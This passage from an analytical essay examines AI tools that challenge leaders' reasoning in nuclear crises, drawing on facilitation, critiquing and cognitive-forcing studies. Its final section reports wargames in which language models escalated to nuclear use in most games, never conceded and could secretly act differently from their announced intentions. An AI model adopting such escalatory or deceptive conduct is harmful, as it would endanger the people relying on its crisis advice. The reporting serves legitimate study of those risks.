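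2. The instructions for scoring described what to look for. Several topics running at once raised the score for a summary, and a member's silence over the last eight to ten messages raised the score for a nudge. Quick agreement without objections raised the score for a devil's advocate. A recent intervention of the same type lowered its score.
3. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote the message, in under 75 words. Otherwise it stayed silent.
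4. If anyone posted while it was scoring or writing, the system threw the message away and started again. This avoids replying to a point that the group has already left behind.

The model had no access to the candidates' ratings unless someone mentioned them. But in the whole-group version, its prompt listed the subjects on which each member had private information, such as teaching or funding. A program for a crisis staff would need a similar list of who reads which reports. Security rules might also forbid the naval officer from telling the diplomat what the submarines are doing. The program could then only suggest that the officer tell the leader directly.

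Facilitated groups were correct much more often. The researchers counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate.

| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct groups | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Private facts about the best candidate that came up, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Groups where every member could see that this candidate was ahead | 15 | 12 | 19 |

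The improvement in correct decisions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022 for each version and 0.009 for the two together). The increase in private facts was statistically clear only when the model wrote to the whole group.

The experiment does not show whether a devil's advocate helps, because none of its conditions tested one intervention alone. Nearly everyone in the facilitated groups saw a summary, while 56% of those who received private messages and 76% of those in the whole-group version saw a devil's advocate message. The summaries may explain much of the result. Their template listed how many exceptional ratings had come up for each candidate, and the candidate with the most was by definition the best. In a nuclear crisis, there is no such tally to reveal an adversary's intentions.

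Greater agreement may also explain part of the gain. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so anything that produced unanimity could raise the score. Facilitated groups sent nearly 60% more messages of agreement, and their odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high. In 11 facilitated groups, no member had seen enough to know that the best candidate was ahead, yet six of those groups voted for that candidate unanimously. Without a facilitator, one of eight such groups did so. These groups reached the right answer without the facts to support it, and in a crisis the same readiness to agree could just as well produce a unanimous mistake.

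Facilitation may also have helped people use what they had heard. When every member could see that the best candidate was ahead, 23 of 31 groups with a facilitator chose that candidate unanimously, compared with 9 of 15 groups without one. These subgroups are all small.

The other large experiment was less encouraging. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities for an international sporting event. The full set of 30 facts favoured a city called Eldoron, but each member's share favoured another, Myloria. Groups had ten minutes and worked in one of four ways: without help, after a single message asking everyone to share what they knew, with a human facilitator, or with GPT-4o as facilitator. The human facilitators were participants without special training. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and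 whenever someone addressed it.

Groups helped by GPT-4o mentioned about three more facts than groups without help, and more than the groups in either of the other conditions. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups without help. One likely reason is that GPT-4o addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, while the human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs.

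The extra facts did not improve the decisions. Eldoron won in 31% of groups without help, 21% of those that saw the single message, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 23% of those with GPT-4o, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues also calculated which city each group would have chosen by counting the good and bad points it had mentioned. By that count, 63% of the GPT-4o groups should have chosen Eldoron, but so should 60% of the groups without help. Mentioning three more of the 30 facts barely changed the result of the count, and most groups that should have chosen Eldoron by this measure chose another city. Groups' choices were also more strongly associated with the facts they raised about Myloria, everyone's initial favourite, than with those they raised about Eldoron.

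In both experiments, a model writing to the whole group brought out more information, although only Córdova's study reported private facts separately. The experiments disagree about whether better decisions follow, and several differences between them could explain why:

- In the city task, everyone started out favouring the same wrong answer. In the hiring task the members disagreed from the start, and one of them already favoured the right candidate.
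- The hiring task had a stated rule for combining the facts. In the city task, people had to judge for themselves how much humidity matters compared with friendly residents.
- About 90% of the city groups were unanimous, and the researchers counted majority decisions anyway, so a facilitator had little to gain by making people agree.
- GPT-5 chose its moment and could argue against an emerging consensus. GPT-4o, an older model, posted on a timer and only collected and organised information.

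A wartime staff that already believes an attack is coming looks more like the city groups, so asking its members to share is probably not enough. Before anyone states a preference, the program could ask each adviser to write down a relevant fact that is missing from the shared summary. Once everyone has seen the new facts, it could stop the discussion and have them reconsider each explanation. Alsobay and colleagues suggest alternating between collecting facts and reflecting on them in this way, but they did not test it.

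Both experiments used strangers who chatted online for about ten minutes about a problem with a right answer. Gruenfeld's results suggest that advisers who know each other might share information more readily, even without a program. But the participants in the two experiments did not belong to rival agencies or have careers to protect. Córdova's paper cites the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which found that several agencies held clues to the plot and that a culture of restricting information had kept anyone from seeing the whole.

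### Assumptions that nobody has stated

Sharing facts does not help when everyone has left out the same thing. In a key assumptions check, the staff writes its conclusion in one sentence and lists everything that has to be true for it to hold, including what seems too obvious to mention. For each item, the staff asks what the evidence is, what would show that the item is false, and what would happen to the conclusion if it were. The staff keeps the items that could overturn the conclusion and drops the rest.

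People find the second step hard because an assumption that everybody shares doesn't feel like one. A language model can help by reading the draft and proposing the premises that are missing between the evidence and the conclusion. If the draft reads "The launchers have left, so we should raise the alert level", a program might return these:

| What has to be true | What supports it | If it is false |
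|---|---|---|
| The adversary will see that the alert is defensive | Only the leader's own intention | The alert may bring on the strike it was meant to deter |
| The bombers are safer dispersed than at their bases | War plans, perhaps written before the adversary had its present missiles | The alert adds risk and protects little |
| The adversary's central leadership controls the launchers | Habit, since no report says who gave the order | A message to the capital may not reach the people who could fire |
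| Warheads travel separately from the launchers, so satellites would see them move | Peacetime practice | The check on warhead movement cannot be trusted |

The first row is the most important, because a government knows its own intentions and easily forgets that the adversary doesn't. The last row casts doubt on the calculated value of the check, because a staff could arrive at 7.2 units without noticing that its figure for the check's reliability came from peacetime. It therefore makes sense to look for assumptions before calculating any values.

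A model can easily list 40 assumptions in a draft, including that the satellites work and that the map is right. The program should keep only those that someone could plausibly doubt and that would change the decision if they were false. It should also quote the sentence in the draft that depends on each assumption, so the author can quickly see whether the criticism is fair.

The evidence for such a check is indirect. Questions about assumptions worked best in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, but the check, like structured analytic techniques in general, has not been well tested.

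### Software that comments on an analyst's draft

American intelligence agencies' analytic standards already cover distinguishing assumptions from underlying information, according to a government call for proposals that HSToday reproduced. The call also says that many structured techniques take so much time that analysts do not use them widely.

REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) is a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It is meant to produce software that reads an analyst's draft, finds relevant evidence the draft leaves out, including evidence against its conclusion, identifies strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning, and turns these findings into comments the analyst can use. The programme's web page, IARPA's *REASON*, compares the software to an automated grammar checker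 and states that the software will not write the report.

In DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*, Steven Rieber, the programme's manager, described how this might work. An analyst who thinks a draft is finished presses a button, and the program points to an overlooked report that contradicts the main claim. The analyst reads the report and lowers the confidence level. Analysts can also ignore any comment. Rieber acknowledged that the task is harder than checking grammar because there are no formal rules for reasoning about complex real-life issues.

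In the missile case, REASON would work on the intelligence assessment hours before the leader saw it. If the draft concluded that the adversary was preparing to launch, the program might find the air force's report on the depot and generate a question about why the draft didn't mention it. It could supply a fact that nobody in the room had read, but only if the fact was in a database it could search and not just in an officer's memory. It would not challenge the leader's choice of action.

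IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) justifies the programme with the case of Curveball, the source behind virtually all American intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants. Curveball had made the story up. Analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and policymakers never received the evidence of his fabrication. A commenting program might have flagged how much of the case depended on one person. But some officials already had reasons to doubt Curveball, and the program could not have made anyone pass a warning on to policymakers.

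IARPA planned to spend nearly four years on REASON and warned that success was not guaranteed. Proposals were due in May 2023. An independent team was to test the technology in repeated cycles, each with about 20 problems that paired a draft report with an analytic question (GovConWire, 2023). The program is evidence that intelligence officials want such a tool, but no test results appear to be public, so it is not yet clear whether the tool works.

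An earlier project, *Co-Arg* (2018), used similar problems to test software that helps analysts build arguments. Analysts used a mix of human sources, intercepted messages and documents to answer questions such as why a fictional finance minister had resigned. They had to justify their assumptions and judge how credible those assumptions were. This is a better test than a question with a single right answer, because a reviewer can see whether an analyst reached a correct conclusion for bad reasons.

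More recent public work shows how easily automated reviewers miss bad reasoning in good prose. *DREAM* (2026) added circular arguments and unsupported claims to research reports while keeping the writing fluent. One existing automated grader lowered its scores by only about 9% on average and often scored a flawed report above a sound one. *DREAM*'s own grader, designed to probe the reasoning, lowered its scores by about 40%. Lowering a score is also much easier than telling an analyst what is wrong.

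*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) comes closer to REASON's task. Its researchers planted defects in reports by cybersecurity analysts and checked by hand whether a model's comments matched those of reference reviewers. In one defective report, the analyst dismissed traffic that might have been an attack because that type of traffic was part of routine operations. The report never examined whether this particular traffic was legitimate. An intelligence analyst could make the same mistake by dismissing a movement of launchers because they leave their bases for an exercise every autumn.

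The division of labour IARPA had in mind may not last. In early 2023, Rieber thought software that could write high-quality intelligence reports by itself was still a long way off. By 2026, the CIA's deputy director said the agency had produced its first fully autonomous report, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The agency also wants AI assistants on all its analysis platforms to draft assessments and verify findings. If the same model does both, an assumption it leaves out of the draft will probably be missing from its comments too.

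## When and how a challenge reaches the leader

A program could comment on an analyst's draft hours before the leader reads anything, or wait until the leader has stated a view. The comment could be a question or a statement, and it could go to the leader alone or to everyone in the room. Staff could be allowed to ignore it or required to answer it before an order goes out. These design choices are separate from the content of the challenge, but a good objection can fail because of them.

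### Programs that criticise the user's own solution

Software designers have had to choose when and how to challenge users since the 1980s. A *critiquing system*, or critic, takes a description of a problem and the user's own solution, then comments on the solution. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006) reviewed such systems for Canada's defence research agency, which was planning one for military planners. *Computers that criticize you* (1993) proposed management software for executives that would determine when and how to offer suggestions, advice and criticism.

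A critiquing program can look for faults by comparing the user's solution with its own or by checking the user's solution against rules. Comparison is a poor fit for an aid meant to challenge leaders without recommending actions, because anyone who reads the differences can infer what the program would have done.

Researchers tested a critic called the Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA) with medical technologists, who used it while identifying the antibodies in a patient's blood. Irandoust lists five kinds of error that AIDA checked for, and each has a rough equivalent in the missile case.

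| What AIDA looked for | Equivalent in the missile case |
|---|---|
| A wrong step | The staff rejected an exercise because leaders went to bunkers, though a full rehearsal would send them there |
| A missing step | Nobody asked whether the warheads had moved |
| An incomplete procedure | Every report behind the conclusion came from the same satellite |
| Data that contradict the answer | The staff concluded that a launch was near, but the warhead storage sites are quiet |
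| An answer that is implausible given the prior probabilities | The staff put a first strike at 60% on two reports that fit self-protection almost as well |

The last check is the one that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) lacks.

*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who used the critic with a control group who had no decision support. This was apparently the experiment the group published in full in 1999. Across four cases, AIDA's users made significantly fewer misdiagnoses (p < 0.000005). They also tended to do better on a case that AIDA's knowledge did not fully cover, which is where people usually make mistakes with automated advice.

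Irandoust cites a more direct comparison, in which Guerlain's group tested a version that criticised the user against one that did the task itself. Error rates did not differ statistically where the computer's knowledge was adequate, but in a case where it was inadequate, misdiagnoses were 29% higher with the automated version. Irandoust attributes this to people staying vigilant when they remain responsible for solving the problem. The figure is second-hand and concerns a single case, but the comparison is about as close as this older research comes to testing an aid that challenges users against one that recommends actions.

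Blood sample analysis has right answers, and technologists make a limited number of known mistakes. The designer of ATTENDING, the first prototype critic, moved from anaesthesiology to the narrower field of hypertension because he thought critics needed a constrained domain. A nuclear crisis is much less constrained than either field. Irandoust also quotes a warning that work in command centres is continuous and nobody announces when one problem ends and the next begins. A critic there would have to infer which decision the user was working on.

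Missing information may be less of an obstacle. In a study that Irandoust describes, human reviewers criticised general practitioners' decisions in 87 patient visits. The reviewers asked for more information 90 times and received it 64% of the time, but 74% of their comments stayed the same afterwards. One reason may be that general comments are less likely to be wrong, but they are also easier to dismiss. The weak objection to the alert, for example, would have fitted any crisis.

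### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* is an interface step that makes the user think or commit before seeing the machine's output. Earlier versions for doctors included checklists, a pause before a diagnosis, and a requirement to explicitly rule out one alternative.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea on AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time and suggested replacements with explanations. Some people saw the advice at once. Others had to click a button to see it, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The results below are for the meals the AI got wrong.

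| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, and people who never saw that advice still did best. Across all the meals, counting both right and wrong advice, 57% chose the right ingredient with forcing and 56% without it, so forcing made almost no difference overall. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so a designer short of time has some reason to pick the quickest.

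The experiment found only a mild dislike of the forcing designs, despite its reputation for showing that people dislike what helps them. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs 3.62 for how much they would like to use them and the simple ones 3.78, a gap that could be due to chance. They found the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64). More worryingly, people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

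Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether forcing helped some people more than others. In the wrong-advice cases, people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*, got the whole replacement right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. The others did so 6% of the time with forcing and 3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at choosing the ingredient to remove, so whether forcing mostly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking depends on the measure.

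The newer experiment by Ghosh and colleagues on AI-written plans similarly found that what worked best differed from what people thought most helpful. They also warn that too much disruption can harm performance, which limits how many such steps a crisis staff could handle.

All of these designs put an obstacle between the user and a machine's answer, but a challenging aid gives no answer. It can still use the same order of events, with the leader writing down a view and a reason before seeing the objection. A reasonable guess is that this order also helps when the output is criticism, but these experiments did not test that.

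### Evidence without a verdict

Computer scientist Tim Miller proposed *evaluative AI* in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The user picks a hypothesis, and the program supplies the evidence for and against it instead of giving an answer. The program may also suggest new hypotheses or filter out unlikely ones, but it does not have to recommend anything. The user can also ask it to compare hypotheses, such as by showing the evidence for a first strike rather than an exercise.

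One way to build this is with *weight of evidence*, the logarithm of how much more likely a report is under one explanation than under another. In base 2, each unit doubles the explanation's odds, and a negative weight counts against it. The invented likelihoods given earlier for the missile case produce these rounded weights for a first strike.

| | Rather than protecting forces | Rather than a coercive signal | Rather than an exercise |
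|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles leave their bases | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Leaders move to bunkers | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Evidence alone | 0.4 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Prior | −3.6 | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Evidence and prior | −3.2 | −0.2 | 2.4 |

The contrast is useful because it shows a leader who questions the first-strike explanation that there is strong evidence against an exercise but almost none against self-protection. But a display that stopped at the third row would favour the first-strike explanation in every column, even though self-protection is nine times as probable once the prior is included.

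Tests of evaluative AI have had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that a weight-of-evidence tool made people more accurate and less reliant on the machine than recommendations did, but also slightly more likely to reject output they should have used. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions. Everyone who received evidence from the AI took longer, and many participants engaged with it only superficially. Miller's co-authorship of the favourable study is a mild reason for caution, though the two tests may have differed because they used different tasks and tools. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working version that helps diagnose skin cancer from images, so building such a tool is at least practical.

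Miller wants the user to control which hypotheses to explore. In the missile case, this control is also a weakness, because a leader who expects an attack may ask only about an attack. The aid could answer that question and then show the strongest alternative explanation, even if the leader didn't ask for one.

### Recommending or extending

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants that both ran on GPT-4o. One recommended investments, while the other asked people to write out their plan and reasons, then added comments in bold to the text, pointing out blind spots and things to consider. The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, managed an imaginary portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old and used each assistant once.

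| | Recommending | Extending |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Gave new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Was helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Preferred overall | 11 people | 10 people |

People who used the extending assistant spread their money over slightly more countries, while those who used the recommending one spread it slightly better over industries. Reicherts and colleagues ran no significance tests, and they made up the prices that satisfaction depended on. Recommendations made people more confident in decisions that later disappointed them, while people who used the extending assistant were as confident beforehand as they were satisfied afterward.

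People who were still making up their minds said the comments helped, but those who had already worked out a full plan tended to defend it. One admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy". Recommendations often came too early, before people had thought at all. Some participants also found GPT-4o's comments too positive.

In the missile case, the leader might write, "The bombers are exposed on their runways, so I want to raise the alert level." After the first clause, the program would insert a comment that the submarines already at sea can retaliate without the bombers. The leader can check this comment quickly because it concerns the leader's own reasoning. But a program that only annotates the leader's case for an alert may never raise the possibility that the adversary is hiding its missiles from air strikes. A participant described a similar limitation, wishing the assistant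 were "less stuck in my way of doing things".

Professionals may want continuous support more than online volunteers do. Reicherts and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pilots accepted it more readily than recommendations and over-relied on it less. The pilots decided faster when they had both.

### Choosing how to deliver a challenge

The aid can offer rival explanations and point out missing facts before the leader has any view. It can offer a counterargument only once the leader is leaning toward a view, but it should do so before that leaning becomes a decision, because a leader who has announced a decision to the cabinet has more to defend than one who has typed two sentences.

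None of these experiments directly compared a question with a statement. A question makes the leader do some of the reasoning, but a statement is easier to check for factual errors. Stating a fact and then asking about it probably works better than either alone, as in "The warhead storage sites have been quiet since the launchers left. What would explain that if they are about to fire?"

Irandoust cites the argument that people may tolerate criticism from a computer better than from a colleague because no one else sees it. Privacy would let a leader change course without embarrassment, but also dismiss a good objection without anyone knowing. In the hiring experiment with AI facilitators, only messages to the whole group clearly brought out more private facts, which supports giving missing facts to everyone. One untested compromise is to send criticism of the leader's reasoning to the leader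 first, with one trusted adviser copied in.

Intelligence analysts may be better direct users of these aids than a head of state. According to research that Irandoust cites, critics seem most useful to people who are already competent at a partly structured task, which describes an intelligence staff better than a politician in a first nuclear crisis. Analysts also have time to check a comment against the reports. But only the leader knows the real reasons for favouring an option, so objections to the choice itself have to reach the leader, usually through an adviser who has read them and agrees with them.

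The hardest choice is whether anyone has to respond to a challenge. If the critic waits to be asked, people ask too late. In one study cited by Irandoust, designers consulted the critic when the design had already become too expensive to repair. Critics that interrupt break people's concentration, and some designers disliked them for it. The facilitator in the hiring experiment spoke only when its score passed a threshold, which is one way to limit interruptions.

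People can click through a compulsory alert without thinking about it. SHOT's *IT errors Case Studies* (2026), from the British scheme that collects reports of transfusion errors, describes a hospital where the laboratory issued the wrong pack of platelets. The computer flagged the mismatch when staff came to collect the pack. The laboratory reissued the same pack, the alert reappeared, and somebody overrode it without finding the cause. The same thing happened at the final check, and the patient received the pack. In another case, a new records system was harder to use at the bedside, and more staff used workarounds such as scanning identification bands that were not attached to the patient. Because SHOT collects reports of failures, these cases don't show how often alerts work.

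A crisis staff could require a written sentence, rather than a click, explaining why the leader is going ahead despite an objection. Someone can still write "noted", but others can then see that nobody answered the objection. This step belongs before a decision to raise the alert level, when there is time to write one.

### Fitting the challenge to the time available

| Time | Challenge | Delivery | Basis |
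|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Full ACH or a premortem | Analysts and advisers do the work, and the leader receives the main results | Experiments support the premortem for finding risks. They give ACH little support |
| Hours | One counterargument and one missing fact | After the leader has recorded a leaning | Mostly inference, with some support from cognitive forcing and the study of extending people's reasoning |
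| Minutes | A few questions, written and rehearsed in advance | An officer reads them as part of the briefing | Inference from checklists in medicine and aviation |

The long methods suit a crisis that allows days, mainly because the staff need time to act on the results. A premortem takes about an hour, but the staff may then need to warn an ally, change a target list or order new intelligence. With ACH, days also leave time to do the arithmetic with software and to combine several analysts' estimates, which improved accuracy when the technique itself did not.

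Limiting the challenge to one objection and one fact when only hours remain is a judgement about attention, and no experiment has tested that number. The objection should concern the assumption most likely to overturn the decision. The fact should be the one with the highest value of information among those that can arrive in time. In the missile case, an afternoon might go like this:

1. At 14:00 the staff circulates the four explanations, before the leader has said anything.
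2. At 14:20 the leader writes down a leaning towards the alert, with the main reason.
3. At 14:30 an adviser brings the leader one objection, that the launchers may be running from air strikes. Everyone on the staff sees the missing fact: whether warheads have joined the launchers.
4. At 16:30 a satellite passes over the storage sites.
5. At 17:00 the leader answers the objection in a sentence and decides.

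Investors in Reicherts's study took about eight minutes on average to write out their reasons. That is practical when a leader has an afternoon to decide, but not in the minutes after a warning of attack.

Somebody has to write the questions for those minutes months in advance, such as "How many independent sensor systems have detected this?", "Which of our forces can still retaliate if we wait?" and "What report is due next, and when?" The answers should be facts that the briefing officer already has. A language model could help to draft the questions and test them against past false alarms, but it would not need to write anything new during the warning itself. In studies cited by Buçinca and colleagues, prompts at the moment of decision improved doctors' diagnoses more than general training about bias did. This is some evidence for the approach, although the doctors were not deciding under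 the threat of a missile attack.

### When there is no time to think

The main objection to all this is that any required step in the last minutes may take away the leader's option to act. Even the 30-second wait from the meal experiment would use a quarter of a two-minute decision time, or a sixth of a three-minute one. If a state keeps its missiles in known silos, an attack might destroy them while its leader was answering a question.

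A simple comparison shows when the objection holds. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *d* the chance that the step makes the leader miss the deadline, and *A* the loss if that happens in a real attack. Let *s* be the chance that, in a false alarm, the step prevents a launch that the leader would otherwise have ordered, and *B* the loss from such a launch. The step is worth requiring if

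(1 − *p*) × *s* × *B* > *p* × *d* × *A*.

Suppose that *d* is 0.10, *s* is 0.02, and the two losses are equal. If the attack is equally likely to be real or false, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.05, so the step does more harm than good. If only one such warning in ten is real, the figures become 0.018 and 0.01, and the step is worth having. It is also worth having at even odds if the country has submarines at sea and the loss from missing the deadline is a tenth of the loss from a mistaken launch. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates for *s* or *d*.

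The objection is therefore strongest for a state that doubts it could retaliate after being hit, which is also the kind of state most likely to launch on a false alarm. The solution is to make the delay *d* as small as possible by putting the facts into the briefing the leader will hear anyway. An order should never have to wait for software to respond, partly because an adversary could then delay retaliation by attacking the software.

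Defenders of challenging aids can also reply that most of the benefit comes before a warning arrives. Planners write the leader's options months or years ahead, and a premortem on each option at that stage uses no warning time. Early in a crisis, a leader who decides against a provocative alert may avoid the conditions in which a false warning looks believable. This is a persuasive reason to focus effort on these earlier stages, but it rests on reasoning about time, and no study has compared a government that used such aids early with one that didn't.

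Exercises could supply some of the missing numbers. A staff can run the same false warning with and without the prepared questions, time each briefing, and count how many players order a launch. The people who would make the decision in a real crisis need to take part, or the questions will be unfamiliar to them when they have two minutes to answer.

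## How the challenger itself can mislead

A challenging aid recommends nothing, but it can still push a leader towards an action through its choice of which explanations to list, which doubts to raise and which option to attack. The people who write its questions therefore influence what the leader worries about.

A program built to attack the favoured option will argue against caution as readily as against action. If the leader in the missile case wants to leave the alert level alone, the program will write the strongest argument for raising it: the bombers are exposed on their runways, the launchers will soon be impossible to find, and a surprise strike would do far more harm than a needless alert. If the leader gives way, the aid has caused an escalation that nobody on the staff proposed. This risk is easy to overlook because the failures that people usually cite in favour of dissent,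 such as Vietnam and Iraq, involved governments set on acting.

One remedy is to have the program argue against both options at equal length. Another is to have it give more space to objections to steps that are hard to undo. The second remedy builds a preference for restraint into the aid. That may be sensible, but a government should adopt the preference openly rather than leave it to whoever writes the prompt. The experiments on machine advocates did not compare these two approaches.

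### Longer lists of dangers

The way an aid divides up the possibilities also matters. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge the probability of a description, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has a support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of *A* as against *B* is

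*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Splitting a possibility into named parts usually raises the total probability people give it, because the names remind them of cases they had overlooked. In one experiment, students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had natural causes, and their average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their average answers added up to 73%. Splitting unnatural causes in the same way raised the total from 32% to 53%.

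In the missile case, suppose that "a first strike" has a support of 1 and "anything else" has a support of 9, so the leader judges a strike to be 10% likely. The aid then lists three kinds of strike: one to pre-empt a disarming attack (support 0.8), a gamble by a leader who is losing the war (0.7), and a launch by a local commander (0.5). Their total support is 2, so the judged probability of a strike rises to 2/11, or 18%, without any new evidence. If the aid also splits "anything else" into hiding, signalling and an exercise, raising its support to 14, the judged probability of a strike falls to 12.5%.

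The theory fits the inflated percentages in the British experiment on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). But the effect can also reverse. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming atypical examples can make people judge the whole category less likely, so a list of far-fetched strike scenarios might reassure a leader who ought to be worried.

Vivid detail may add to the problem by making an attack seem more likely. In a 1978 study by John Carroll, people who imagined a particular candidate winning the 1976 US presidential election then thought that result more likely. Software can now turn a possible first strike into an animated map with missile tracks and a countdown. A staff that sees the same simulated strike every week may start to plan around it, and the adversary may detect the precautions and mistake them for preparations to attack. The adversary's reaction would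 then seem to confirm the simulation. This is plausible, but the case for it rests on laboratory effects and invented scenarios. Practice with simulations could also teach a staff to distrust its first reaction.

The simplest remedy is to break down the dangerous and harmless explanations in equal detail, and to ask for the probability of a strike versus everything else before showing any list. Rescaling the percentages to add up to 100 helped the British analysts, but it cannot correct a lopsided list, because the percentages may already add up to 100, as the inflated 18% and the remaining 82% do in the example above.

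### The Team B precedent

Human critics have steered governments in the same way. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts challenge the official estimates of Soviet strategic power, after members of a presidential advisory board complained that the estimates were too mild. Three outside panels received the same intelligence as the government's analysts. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet objectives, now remembered as Team B. Team B acknowledged in its report that the organisers had deliberately chosen people who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the official estimates did.

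Team B concluded that Moscow was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and that American analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought as they did. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have built 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. It also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, and took this as a hint that one might already be in service. This went beyond Heuer's reasonable advice to keep an unproved explanation on the list.

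In 1989 a CIA review found that official estimates from 1974 to 1986 had generally overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. The critics had raised an estimate that was already too high.

Pipes later replied that bomber counts were irrelevant because the panel's subject was intentions. Defenders also say that the panel was meant to argue one side, because the government's analysts supplied the other, and that official estimates in the 1960s had understated Soviet missile deployments. Soviet military writers did discuss winning a nuclear war. However, a 1995 study for the Pentagon, drawing on interviews with former Soviet officials, concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly nuclear weapons deterred the leadership. Team B therefore seems to have pushed in the wrong direction on intentions too.

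A Senate committee criticised Team B's narrow membership in 1978. The exercise didn't include a second panel with a milder view of Moscow, which would have been the obvious remedy. The same mistake is now much easier to make, since a one-line prompt to "challenge optimistic assumptions about the adversary" would recreate Team B.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model has its own habits even when nobody has chosen a side for it. The best-known evidence is from the King's College London wargames that Peters cites. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

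The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each action had a score, such as 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for a limited tactical nuclear strike, 850 for a threat to destroy cities, and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw a description of each action but not its score.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of games reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. The mildest action they chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all actions.

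| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with tactical nuclear use by this model | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached the level of strategic threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

Twelve of the games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's median highest score per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, and the share of its games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons rose from 17% to 100%. A model that looks restrained in a test without a deadline could therefore write much more aggressive scenarios in a crisis.

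But deadlines may not be the cause. Payne acknowledges that they came with particular scenarios, and those scenarios also had alarming stakes. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive, and in another, defeat meant the end of the government. The rules also rewarded escalation by giving territory to the side that took the more forceful action in a turn.

The figures for all-out war also need care because they include both deliberate choices and simulated accidents. Gemini chose all-out war once, but both of GPT-5.2's cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by randomly making some nuclear moves more extreme. A forum post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, adds that one of these accidents escalated a move by three steps and that both ended the game immediately, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to respond to the accident.

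In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (War on the Rocks, April 2026), Panda and Reddie argue that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Keay makes a similar point in the RUSI article. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the games as forecasts of war. It is less reassuring about an aid that challenges leaders, because the model's own tendencies would shape what the leader reads.

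Panda and Reddie suspect that the habits come from training texts. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about backing down, and governments publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about de-escalation and how to tolerate defeat, but nobody has yet shown that this would change a model's behaviour.

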